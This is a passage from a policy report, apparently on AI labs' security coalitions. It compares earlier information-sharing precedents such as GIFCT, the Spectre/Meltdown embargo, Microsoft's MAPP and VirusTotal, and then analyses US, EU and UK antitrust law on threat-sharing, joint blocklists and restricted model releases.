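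Corrections have made less progress. Members can now record whether they agree with an entry, but GIFCT (2025) reported that only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2024, and the figure was the same a year later. About 2.35 million of the 2.4 million hashes had none. Most feedback agreed with the entry, which is mildly reassuring, but the entries members checked may not be representative. Researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, reviewed the database's use and effectiveness in 2024, but checking individual entries is harder because the database contains only hashes and privacy law limits how long companies may keep the removed material.

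Control also stayed with the founders for years. Allison-Hope and colleagues said in 2021 that a board of four founding companies was not sustainable, but the board's first elected members, Discord and Twitch, did not join until 2026. AI labs that share detection signatures should therefore not expect to find most mistakes through voluntary feedback, or to give outsiders much control through an advisory committee.

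Mistakes may matter more for AI labs than they have for GIFCT. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (Global Network Initiative, 2025) describes an October 2025 discussion in which participants warned that sharing usernames and web addresses is more likely to cause misidentification than sharing hashes of files. One participant added that refusing to use such tools would probably do more harm to human rights than using them, especially where children are at risk. The case for sharing is strongest when the harm is severe and easy to define.

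### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

In 2017, researchers at Google, other companies and universities independently discovered the processor design flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is certain that a program needs them. A malicious program could use traces of this early work to read passwords or other secrets from memory. The danger was greater in cloud computing, where different customers' programs can run on the same processor.

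Google told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in June 2017. The companies agreed to an embargo, in which those who knew would stay silent until a set date so they could prepare fixes. ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* notes that Google's warning started a 90-day notice period. That period would have expired by the end of September, but the companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. News of the flaws got out early, and SecurityWeek reported that the announcement moved to 3 January.

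At least parts of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known about the chip flaws since June, according to a congressional letter described in Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. These seven companies made most of the affected processors and operating systems, and three of them were also the largest cloud providers. Smaller cloud providers rented out the same kinds of processor but were not among the seven. According to the letter, the announcement caught many firms "off guard", and others had received late notice or could not fully assess the risk because of the embargo.

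Intel also did not tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, about the flaws until they were public. Intel's explanation, according to AppleInsider, was that hackers had not exploited them. This is a fair reason for not alerting the public, but a weaker one for not telling a security agency, whose job includes preparing for attacks that have not happened yet. If the agency had learned of the flaws only after an attack was detected, it would have had little time to prepare hospitals or power companies.

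The embargo gave the seven companies about six months to work on fixes, and Intel knew of no attacks during that time. Some secrecy was clearly sensible, because processor makers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to coordinate their fixes. The known harm to outsiders was lost preparation time, and the congressional letters did not identify any company that attackers broke into because it learned of the flaws too late. Still, the embargo gave the three large cloud providers months to prepare that some of their smaller competitors did not have.

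In January 2018, after the announcement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the seven companies to explain who had set up the embargo and how. It also asked why they had not included healthcare organisations, manufacturers and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). The committee published the companies' replies. Its chairman and his Senate counterpart then raised concerns about the disclosure process with the CERT Coordination Center, a body that helps companies manage the disclosure of flaws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. The public therefore learned more about how the companies had chosen the group, but too late to affect that choice.

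The 2017 group included the companies that had to make the fixes but few of those that had to install them. Glasswing has done somewhat better by soon admitting power, water and healthcare organisations, but CISA, like US-CERT in 2017, was not included at first.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

Attackers can find software flaws by studying the patches Microsoft releases each month. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), launched in 2008, gives selected security vendors technical details of these flaws, typically two weeks before the patches come out, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. Vendors can then update their antivirus or firewall products to block attacks as soon as Microsoft publishes the patch. To join, they need Microsoft's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

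Members often received proof-of-concept code, a small program that shows how a flaw works. A vendor can run it to check that its product blocks the attack, but an attacker can adapt it for real attacks. A leak is especially dangerous because it happens before Microsoft has published a patch. Attackers then get the two-week head start meant for defenders, while most customers don't know they need protection.

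Microsoft blamed a Chinese member of its Active Protections Program (MAPP) for a leak in 2012, and the security company TecnetOne mentions a suspected leak before attacks on Exchange email servers in 2021. Suspicion arose again in July 2025, when attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that MAPP members had received notices about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought someone in the programme had most likely used the information to create the attacks.

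His explanation is plausible, but the public evidence is circumstantial. Most of the attack traffic came from China, which would also be true if Chinese hackers had found the flaws themselves. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but declined to name any member as the source.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025) that the company was limiting access for members of its early-warning program in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments, including China. These members now receive general written descriptions but no proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini (*After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). The title of a policy brief from the American think tank FDD, *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), therefore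 overstates the change, since Chinese members still receive some information.

The new rule applies even without proof that a vendor leaked anything. A Chinese vendor might keep every promise it made to Microsoft and still have to tell its government about a flaw. But the rule also affects vendors that never leaked, and their customers may now wait longer for protection. Many of those customers are presumably Chinese businesses with no part in any attack.

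Any AI lab with partners in several countries faces a similar problem, because a contract cannot override a partner's legal duties to its government. MAPP is also evidence for giving members different levels of access, as Anthropic now does, because Microsoft could withhold the most dangerous material from some members without expelling them. However, Microsoft did so 13 years after the first known leak, which suggests that a lab should decide in advance what each kind of member needs.

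### VirusTotal's contribution rule

VirusTotal, a Google service, lets anyone submit a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus scanners flag it. In return for providing their scanners, antivirus companies receive new malware samples, which help them improve their products. Paying users can also retrieve results in bulk through an API, which lets one program request data from another.

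The Register (2016) reported that a growing number of security start-ups were using VirusTotal's results without providing a scanner. A Trend Micro executive claimed in Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* that some smaller firms had built their business on the data, using other companies' verdicts in place of their own malware signatures. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. Suppose ten vendors each spend $5 million a year analysing malware, and an eleventh copies their verdicts for almost nothing. The eleventh can charge less. If it takes enough of the other vendors' customers, they have good reason to stop contributing, and the shared results then get worse for everyone.

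In *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016), VirusTotal announced that every scanning company had to put its own scanner on the public site to keep receiving antivirus results through the API. New scanners also needed certification or an independent review that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body.

Established vendors generally welcomed the change. Bitdefender said it would serve the public better, according to Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security's 'Old Guard' And New Generation*. The effect on newer vendors seems to have depended on their size and technology. Palo Alto Networks (2016) said its customers would notice no difference because it still received file samples and did not rely on other vendors' verdicts. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but a large company with its own sources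 could probably cope with the change.

A smaller product, WinAntiRansom, may have had more trouble. It allowed only approved programs to run, so it had no conventional scanner to contribute. A user on the forum thread *So I guess WinAntiRansom has indeed abandoned their VT integration?* wrote that Google had cut it off without notice and that its developer could not even buy access. This second-hand account is weak evidence of how many vendors suffered, but it illustrates a problem with the rule. VirusTotal wanted contributions in the form that established vendors already produced, and a company with a different method could not easily comply, even if it was willing.

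Other parts of VirusTotal's policy favoured the existing industry. In its 2016 announcement, VirusTotal said that nobody should use the service in ways that could "directly or indirectly hinder" antivirus companies, and its *Historic Terms of Service* bans uses that compete with them. These rules affect newcomers with better products as well as copycats, since both hinder antivirus companies. VirusTotal also told users not to compare antivirus products by their results on the site. It had a good technical reason, since the scanners there may lack features of the full products, but the rule also discouraged buyers from using a cheap way to find out whether a famous brand was missing threats.

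VirusTotal had a strict policy towards scanning companies. A later VirusTotal post describes building an integration with CrowdStrike, then a fairly young company, so the policy did not keep all newcomers out. There are no public figures on whether the policy increased contributions or how many companies lost access.

Threat exchanges between AI labs could face the same free-riding problem if they admit members that only receive warnings. A contribution rule would prevent this, but a hospital or a small developer may have no detection signatures to offer. Such members could still report which warnings were wrong, and GIFCT's experience suggests such reports are scarce. VirusTotal also warned antivirus companies not to copy each other's signatures without checking them, and AI labs likewise need to check shared warnings before they block an account.

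### Where the comparison fails

The four precedents involved narrower information than AI labs now control, and most of it lost its exclusivity sooner or on a known date.

| What members receive | What they can do with it | When outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| A hash from GIFCT | Recognise copies of one file | Only if they join |
| Details of the processor flaws | Repair or attack affected computers | After about six months |
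| A MAPP notice | Block or exploit a flaw in Microsoft's products | Partly when Microsoft publishes a patch, about two weeks later |
| VirusTotal results | Judge whether a file is malicious | Immediately for single files; scanning companies must contribute to get bulk results |
| A detection signature from another AI lab | Find and restrict accounts that fit the pattern | Only if they join or a lab chooses to tell them |
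| Access to Mythos Preview | Search many kinds of software for flaws, write patches and improve products | Anthropic set no date at the launch |

Earlier closed security groups shared information with narrow uses, such as hashes that help sites remove particular videos or notices about SharePoint. A general-purpose model can also help its users write software, so access to it is worth more to a competitor. Excluding a company from a strong model may therefore do more commercial harm than excluding it from these earlier groups did. The precedents are also of little help in deciding whether a lab should release such a model, since none of them involved a tool that attackers could use against many kinds of software.

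Microsoft cannot take back leaked proof-of-concept code, but a lab can cut off an intruder's access to a model it hosts. MAPP's history is therefore a better guide to what happens when members leak flaws that a model has found than when an outsider briefly gains access to the model itself.

GIFCT's members and VirusTotal's contributors built their shared resources together, so a company that helped build one also has a reasonable claim to a say in its rules. Anthropic built Mythos Preview, so a company that wants to use it has no similar claim. The hospitals left out of the 2017 embargo had a different complaint, because they already depended on processors whose makers knew of a flaw and had not told them. An outsider to Glasswing is in much the same position if a member finds a flaw in software the outsider already uses. The outsider may have no right to the model, but it has a strong claim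 to learn about the flaw as soon as telling it would do more good than harm.

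## What competition law permits

Excluding a company from a security group, as happened to many in 2017, is not by itself illegal. Competition law protects competition rather than individual firms, so an excluded firm usually has a remedy only if its exclusion leaves customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. The main rule for American coalitions is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with other countries. A convicted company can be fined up to $100 million, and a convicted individual can be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for conduct such as price fixing, so a security coalition is more likely to face a civil suit, in which an injured firm can claim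 three times its losses.

### The questions a court asks

Courts read Section 1 of the Sherman Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints of trade. A contract restrains the people who sign it, so a literal reading would outlaw almost every business contract. Cross (2021) writes in *Antitrust Law*, a guide for federal judges, that a court has to decide whether separate firms agreed to restrain trade and, if so, whether the restraint was unreasonable.

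Firms can make an agreement without writing it down, and a court can infer one from how they behaved. But firms that react in the same way to the same event have not necessarily agreed on anything. If Google and OpenAI each close a user's account after finding independently that it was used to attack computers, they have acted separately. If they promised each other in advance to close the accounts of any user that either one flags, they have made an agreement, even if the same accounts are closed. Courts generally treat rules that competitors adopt through their own association as an agreement between them, even if the association is a non-profit such as the Frontier Model Forum.

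The court then chooses a test, normally the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it. Under the per se rule, the court condemns the agreement without that weighing. Cross explains that judges reserve the per se rule for restraints with no plausible benefit to competition and for kinds of restraint that have almost always proved harmful. Courts have little experience of coalitions between AI labs, which makes the rule of reason more likely. They can also take a "quick look" and skip some steps, for example by clearing an agreement between firms whose market shares are too low to do harm.

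The Supreme Court set out the steps of a rule of reason case in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, using either direct evidence, such as higher prices, or evidence of market power and likely harm. The defendants must then show that the agreement benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a substantially less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. The defendants don't need to have chosen the least restrictive arrangement possible.

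Harm to competition is often the hardest part to prove. In the earlier example of two payroll companies, the one without access to the restricted model ended up with a less secure product. If ten other payroll companies had access, hospitals would still have plenty of choice, and the excluded company would probably lose its case. If the company with access were its only competitor, the exclusion could leave hospitals with only one acceptable supplier.

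### When a group may exclude a competitor

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) shows when a court will condemn exclusion from a group outright. Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. Non-members could buy from its warehouse at the same prices, but members also received a share of its profits. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific sued, and an appeals court applied the per se rule because the cooperative had not given Pacific a fair procedure.

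The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the per se rule applies to such an expulsion only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. In the boycotts the Court had condemned outright, the firms were often dominant and had cut a competitor off from a supply, facility or market it needed. They also had no plausible argument that the boycott made business more efficient.

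A developer that the Frontier Model Forum turned away would probably have to argue its case under the rule of reason. The Forum's members may have market power together, but a developer can detect abuse on its own service and compete without their warnings. The argument that access to Mythos Preview was essential was stronger in April 2026, when outsiders had no close substitute, than in June, when they could buy GPT-5.5.

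*Northwest* also limits what antitrust law can do to make coalitions accountable. The Court did not treat the lack of a hearing as a violation in itself, so a coalition can reject an applicant without giving reasons and still comply with antitrust law.

### Safety as a justification

The main legal obstacle for coalitions that justify their agreements on safety grounds is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society would have to ask Congress to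 change that policy.

Competition law can take safety into account when it improves what customers get. Labs that share attack signatures can each offer a more secure service at a lower cost, and customers can still choose between them. Labs that agree to sell a capable model to fewer companies might also make the public safer, but they would be arguing that competition to sell it is dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), where engineers had used it to defend a ban on competitive bidding.

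The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to information in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, claiming that insurers would misread them and refuse to pay for needed treatment. The Court refused to let the dentists decide for their customers what information was too dangerous to have. An agreement to withhold details of a software flaw has a better justification, since attackers could use the details against the people the agreement protects.

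One appeals court has been more open to a safety defence. The American Medical Association had effectively organised a boycott of chiropractors, and in *Wilk v. AMA* the Seventh Circuit allowed it to defend itself by showing that it had a genuine and reasonable concern for patient care and that a less restrictive measure would not have been enough. The association lost in 1990, partly because it could have tried informing the public. Other courts need not accept this defence, but it suggests that a lab coalition would want evidence of what danger it feared, how it tested for that danger, and why a warning or a technical safeguard would not have been enough.

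Safety standards carry a different risk because companies can use them to exclude a competitor's product, as happened in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Many American governments adopt a private association's electrical code into law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings, asked the association to approve it. Producers of steel conduit objected that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where they defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the legal protection for lobbying governments did not cover this conduct, so the jury's award of $3.8 million, before tripling, stood.

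The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents companies with a commercial interest from biasing the result. The Forum's jailbreak framework does fairly well on this test so far, because the Forum has published its criteria and invited comments. The risk to competition would grow if members set a threshold that a competitor's open model was bound to fail. It would also grow if they agreed that nobody should buy models with a poor score, because a standard that suppliers agree to enforce restrains competition much more than one that customers can ignore.

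### Exchanging information and choosing customers

Competitors may exchange some kinds of information but not others. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States told each other on request what they had last charged particular customers. The Supreme Court found this illegal because it tended to keep prices stable. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), it explained that such exchanges are not illegal per se and that courts should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Courts are still applying these ideas to new technology. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent appeals court decision that revived claims over shared pricing software and emphasized allegations about nonpublic data.

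Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold most of the enterprise AI market, which makes sharing information with each other riskier under competition law. They therefore need to be careful about what they share, especially news of unreleased models.

An older case is more favorable to the labs. Cement makers in the 1920s promised builders a fixed price for the cement needed on a specific job, and some builders cheated by ordering more than the job required. The makers exchanged information to catch them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court held that sharing information to prevent fraud was lawful where the makers had not agreed on how to act on the information. Labs that warn each other about fraudulent accounts are doing something similar.

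A firm acting alone has much more freedom. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company can generally decide for itself with whom to deal. Even a monopolist rarely has a duty to help its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court reasoned that forcing firms to share what they have built could discourage them from building it, and would require judges to set the terms of sharing.

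The main exception to a firm's freedom to refuse to deal is narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell lift tickets to its smaller rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation and, unlike Section 1, can apply to a firm acting alone. Section 2 requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it, and courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market.

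### Four arrangements under these tests

Suppose the Forum's members send each other attack signatures, and each member decides separately how to respond. They have agreed to share information, so Section 1 applies, but a court would almost certainly use the rule of reason. An excluded developer would struggle to show that the exchange raised prices or reduced choice. The members could lower their legal risk by sending signatures only to security staff, and by withholding warnings about unreleased models from anyone who sets prices or launch dates.

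The legal position changes if members agree that a user flagged at one lab will lose access to all of them, because that agreement is a concerted refusal to deal, also called a group boycott. In the dentists' case, the Supreme Court said it had generally limited the per se rule for boycotts to cases in which firms with market power pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. Ransomware gangs do not compete with the labs, so the rule of reason should apply to a blocklist of such gangs.

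A start-up that trains a cheaper model on a lab's answers may well become a competitor, and a 1941 Supreme Court decision is a serious warning to labs that want to block it together. Other manufacturers were copying expensive dresses designed by members of the Fashion Originators' Guild and selling the copies cheaply, so the members agreed not to supply shops that sold them. The Court held the boycott illegal and said it would have been so even if state law had prohibited the copying. Labs that jointly block a start-up for breaking a contract term against competing products would be in a similar position to the Guild. Labs would have a better case for jointly blocking a network of fraudulent accounts, because each lab has its own reason to exclude customers who lie about who they are.

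A blocklist's error rate matters even under the rule of reason, because it can show that a less restrictive rule would have worked. In the earlier example, requiring two flags instead of one protected nearly all the lawful users while missing few more abusers. A plaintiff could do the same calculation with the labs' real figures to show that the labs did not need the stricter rule.

A single lab restricting its own release has the strongest legal position of the four. Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to a company is not an agreement, and a Section 2 claim would be difficult because a rival caught up within about two months. Anthropic's contracts with its partners are agreements, but the Supreme Court held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule for boycotts applies only to agreements between direct competitors. Courts normally judge a contract between a supplier and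 its customer under the rule of reason.

The lab could lose some of this protection by letting partners choose who else can join. If Google had joined Glasswing on condition that Anthropic exclude a particular cloud company, the two would have agreed on the exclusion. If several competing partners had each accepted the condition knowing that the others would too, a court might infer a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. Either would make Singh's case against Glasswing much stronger, but no public evidence suggests that either happened.

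Finally, partners might agree to keep their findings from outsiders. Software makers often need to do this temporarily, and a court would probably accept an embargo that ends when a patch is ready. A permanent ban on sharing with non-members would be much harder to defend. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the news agency's rules barred member newspapers from selling its news to non-members and let them make it hard for local competitors to join. The Supreme Court upheld a ruling against these restrictions, even though non-members could get news elsewhere.

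| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the United States | Facts that help the coalition | Facts that hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members exchange attack signatures | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Technical, recent data on attacks; each member decides alone how to respond | Launch plans, prices or lists of customers in the exchange |
| Members enforce a joint blocklist | Rule of reason for criminals; some risk of the per se rule if it targets competitors | Fraud or attacks that each lab confirms; a way to correct mistakes | High combined market share; automatic blocking; enforcement of terms against competing products |
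| One lab restricts a model's release | Usually lawful; Section 2 applies only with monopoly power or a real prospect of it | The lab chooses alone, and close substitutes exist | Partners can veto their competitors; the lab cuts off a rival it used to supply |
| Partners keep findings from outsiders | Rule of reason for a temporary embargo; possibly condemned if permanent and aimed at competitors | A fixed end date; a warning to everyone who must install the fix | Members sell protection based on the secret, or agree never to tell competitors |

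These are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on any of these arrangements between AI labs. A Section 1 case can take years, so a coalition may change or disappear before a court decides whether it was lawful.

### Protection for sharing threat information

Labs can rely on more than court cases when they coordinate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. But these routes give different degrees of protection, and most leave private companies free to sue.

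The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued their statement on cyber-threat sharing on 10 April 2014. According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, they reasoned that technical information about attacks is very different from information about prices or output, and that sharing it reduces costs. They also warned against using an exchange "as a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition", as quoted in the National Law Review.

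The FTC and DOJ statement does not create a safe harbour, a set of defined conditions under which the agencies promise not to challenge conduct. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement does not protect companies from liability. A court in a private case may find it persuasive but can disagree with it. A Mondaq article on AI also notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether labs may coordinate over capabilities or release dates.

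The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further because it exempts specified conduct from antitrust law. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies can exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and help each other investigate and stop attacks. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Another provision protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules.

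This exemption covers only part of what AI labs want to share. It applies to threats against computer systems and the information on them, so it would protect a warning about someone using a model to break into hospital computers. A warning about someone asking a model how to make a pathogen would not normally qualify, because the danger is to people rather than computers. The Forum's agreement covers both kinds of warning.

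Distillation is a borderline case. A campaign that uses stolen identities or gets around technical controls could count as a threat to a lab's systems. But federal law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A business account is not obviously a consumer account, so the exclusion may not apply to a start-up that pays for access and trains on the answers. Even so, the start-up's breach of contract looks more like a commercial dispute than an attack on a computer. This uncertainty helps explain why Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on distillation.

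The Act also does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* and the sections that follow it. The exemption therefore covers sending a signature but not promising to block whoever matches it. The labs could not safely argue that a boycott means only action against competitors. In a 1978 case about medical malpractice insurance, the U.S. Supreme Court read "boycott" in a different statute to cover insurers acting together against policyholders.

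The Act does not require a company to share a warning with anyone, even a company that has received an earlier indicator. Congress wanted to encourage voluntary sharing and may have been right that a duty to share would discourage it. Without such a duty, a coalition can use the exemption while sharing warnings only with its own members.

Congress has also made the exemption unreliable by renewing it for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) records that it expired on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and expired again for several days after 30 January 2026. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a defence bill, passed by the House of Representatives, that would extend the Act through 2035. As of early November,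 the Senate had not begun to debate its version. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee handles the law, wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the Act expires, it will still protect sharing that took place while it was in force. New exchanges would lose the exemption, but most would still be legal under the rule of reason. The practical harm would be delay, because a company's lawyers may want to review each exchange first, and the threat signature would get older in the meantime.

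### Protection for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, protects certain joint research ventures and standards bodies. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, the act also limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses. A rival that lost $2 million could then recover $2 million plus interest instead of triple damages of $6 million.

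Labs could use this Act to test safeguards together or to develop a method for detecting misuse. It would not cover sharing prices or marketing plans when that was unnecessary for the research, or agreeing on which customers each lab will serve. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act's protection as only partial.

The Act protects a standards body only if it is open, balances the interests of those involved and provides an appeals process. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the body. The Frontier Model Forum would have difficulty meeting these conditions with its jailbreak framework, because only its six large members take part in revising the text. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could qualify if the three companies gave smaller developers and customers a real role.

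The agencies currently offer no guidance on other kinds of cooperation. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which are no longer in effect, included what Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones". The general zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The three largest labs would be far above that limit, so the guidelines would have helped a group of small developers more than those labs.

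The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because they no longer reflected court decisions, according to Cadwalader. They had withdrawn older guidance on information exchange in 2023. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into a replacement, asking about information sharing among other things. They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published a draft since. Existing law still applies, but companies have less help predicting how the agencies will use it.

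### Asking the Justice Department in advance

A company can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the company's proposed conduct. The department's Antitrust Division had not run the business review programme since 2021 but relaunched it on 8 July 2026. Glasswing's members were therefore unlikely to get a letter when they joined in April.

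Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) explains how the procedure works. The company describes its plan, supplies all relevant data and answers any further questions. The Division can say that it has no present intention of challenging the plan, say that it may challenge it, or decline to give an opinion. It issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021 and generally replied within three to six months. Staff shortages could now delay its replies.

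This timetable suits a permanent exchange better than an urgent release. If defenders have a head start of about four months, a lab that waited six months for a letter would lose all of it. The programme covers only proposed conduct, so the Forum could not get approval for what its members are already doing. It could, however, ask about admitting new members or creating a joint blocklist. The Division normally publishes the request along with its reply, so outsiders could read both.

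Security groups have used the Justice Department's business review procedure before. In a 2000 letter, the Antitrust Division said it had no intention of challenging a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to let energy companies exchange information about cyber threats. The plan limited the exchange to security matters and excluded prices. That letter was the basis for much of the 2014 antitrust statement on sharing cybersecurity information, and an AI lab could model its own request on the institute's.

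A favourable letter does not give immunity, because courts and private companies can ignore it and the Division can change its mind. On 5 August 2026, four weeks after the relaunch, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. It explained that ISS now gave advice on corporate operations, which the original letter had excluded, and that two firms controlled more than 90% of the market. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) discusses the relaunch and the withdrawal together to illustrate the value and limits of such guidance.

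The ISS letter lasted 39 years before it was withdrawn, so new letters may still be useful. But AI coalitions change much faster than ISS did. A letter based on Glasswing's April arrangement would have been out of date within months, and the members would have needed to go back to the Division after each major change.

### How EU and UK law differ

The European Union and the United Kingdom also prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and both can apply their rules to American labs whose agreements affect EU or UK markets. The main EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An agreement that breaks it is void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

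Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable to that benefit, and the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The companies must prove that they meet all four conditions. They assess their own agreements and don't need prior approval, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

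These conditions explicitly allow companies to rely on technical progress, which could include better security. But the consumers who bear the cost of the restriction must also share the benefit. Suppose that a security agreement between labs costs their customers €10 million a year in higher prices and prevents €50 million of cybercrime across the whole population. If the customers would have suffered a tenth of that crime, they gain €5 million and the agreement fails this condition. If they would have suffered half of it, they gain €25 million and the agreement passes. The Commission's 2023 guidelines use this method for sustainability agreements, and the labs would have to persuade the Commission that it also suits security. An American court would normally ignore the €50 million benefit unless it came through better or cheaper AI services.

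EU courts also recognise that some rules serving a legitimate public aim do not breach Article 101. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. The court has since held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. It might therefore cover a shared safety procedure, but it would not cover a boycott of rivals.

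A case from Slovakia is a close parallel to a joint blocklist. Three large banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer that competed with them, and argued in their defence that it was operating without the necessary licence. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that Akcenta's alleged illegality was irrelevant to whether the banks had restricted competition, because enforcing the law is a job for public authorities. The banks could have complained to the regulator. If AI labs jointly refused to serve a Chinese rival because they believed it was copying their models illegally, they could expect the same ruling in Europe.

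A single dominant firm has somewhat less freedom to refuse to supply rivals in the EU than in the United States. Article 102 can require it to supply a rival, though usually only if the input is indispensable. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, the Court of Justice applied a less strict test because Google had developed the platform for others to use as well. The court also accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal. A dominant lab could therefore defend a restricted release on security grounds, but it would need evidence of the danger.

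The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains nearly the same prohibition and the same conditions for an exception. In 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said it would count a climate agreement's benefits to everyone in the country, not only to the affected customers. It has limited this approach to climate change, so the €50 million in the example would not all count for a security agreement.

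British ministers can go further and exclude an agreement from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They did so in 2020 to let supermarkets share data on stocks and staff during the pandemic. A similar order could cover a security coalition. These orders are public legislation, so outsiders could read exactly what it allowed.

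## Agreeing on pace and asking for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government for relief from antitrust law so that frontier labs could coordinate a slower pace of development. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), opened a debate about pacing agreements, which are legally much riskier than sharing warnings.

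### How a pacing agreement differs from sharing warnings

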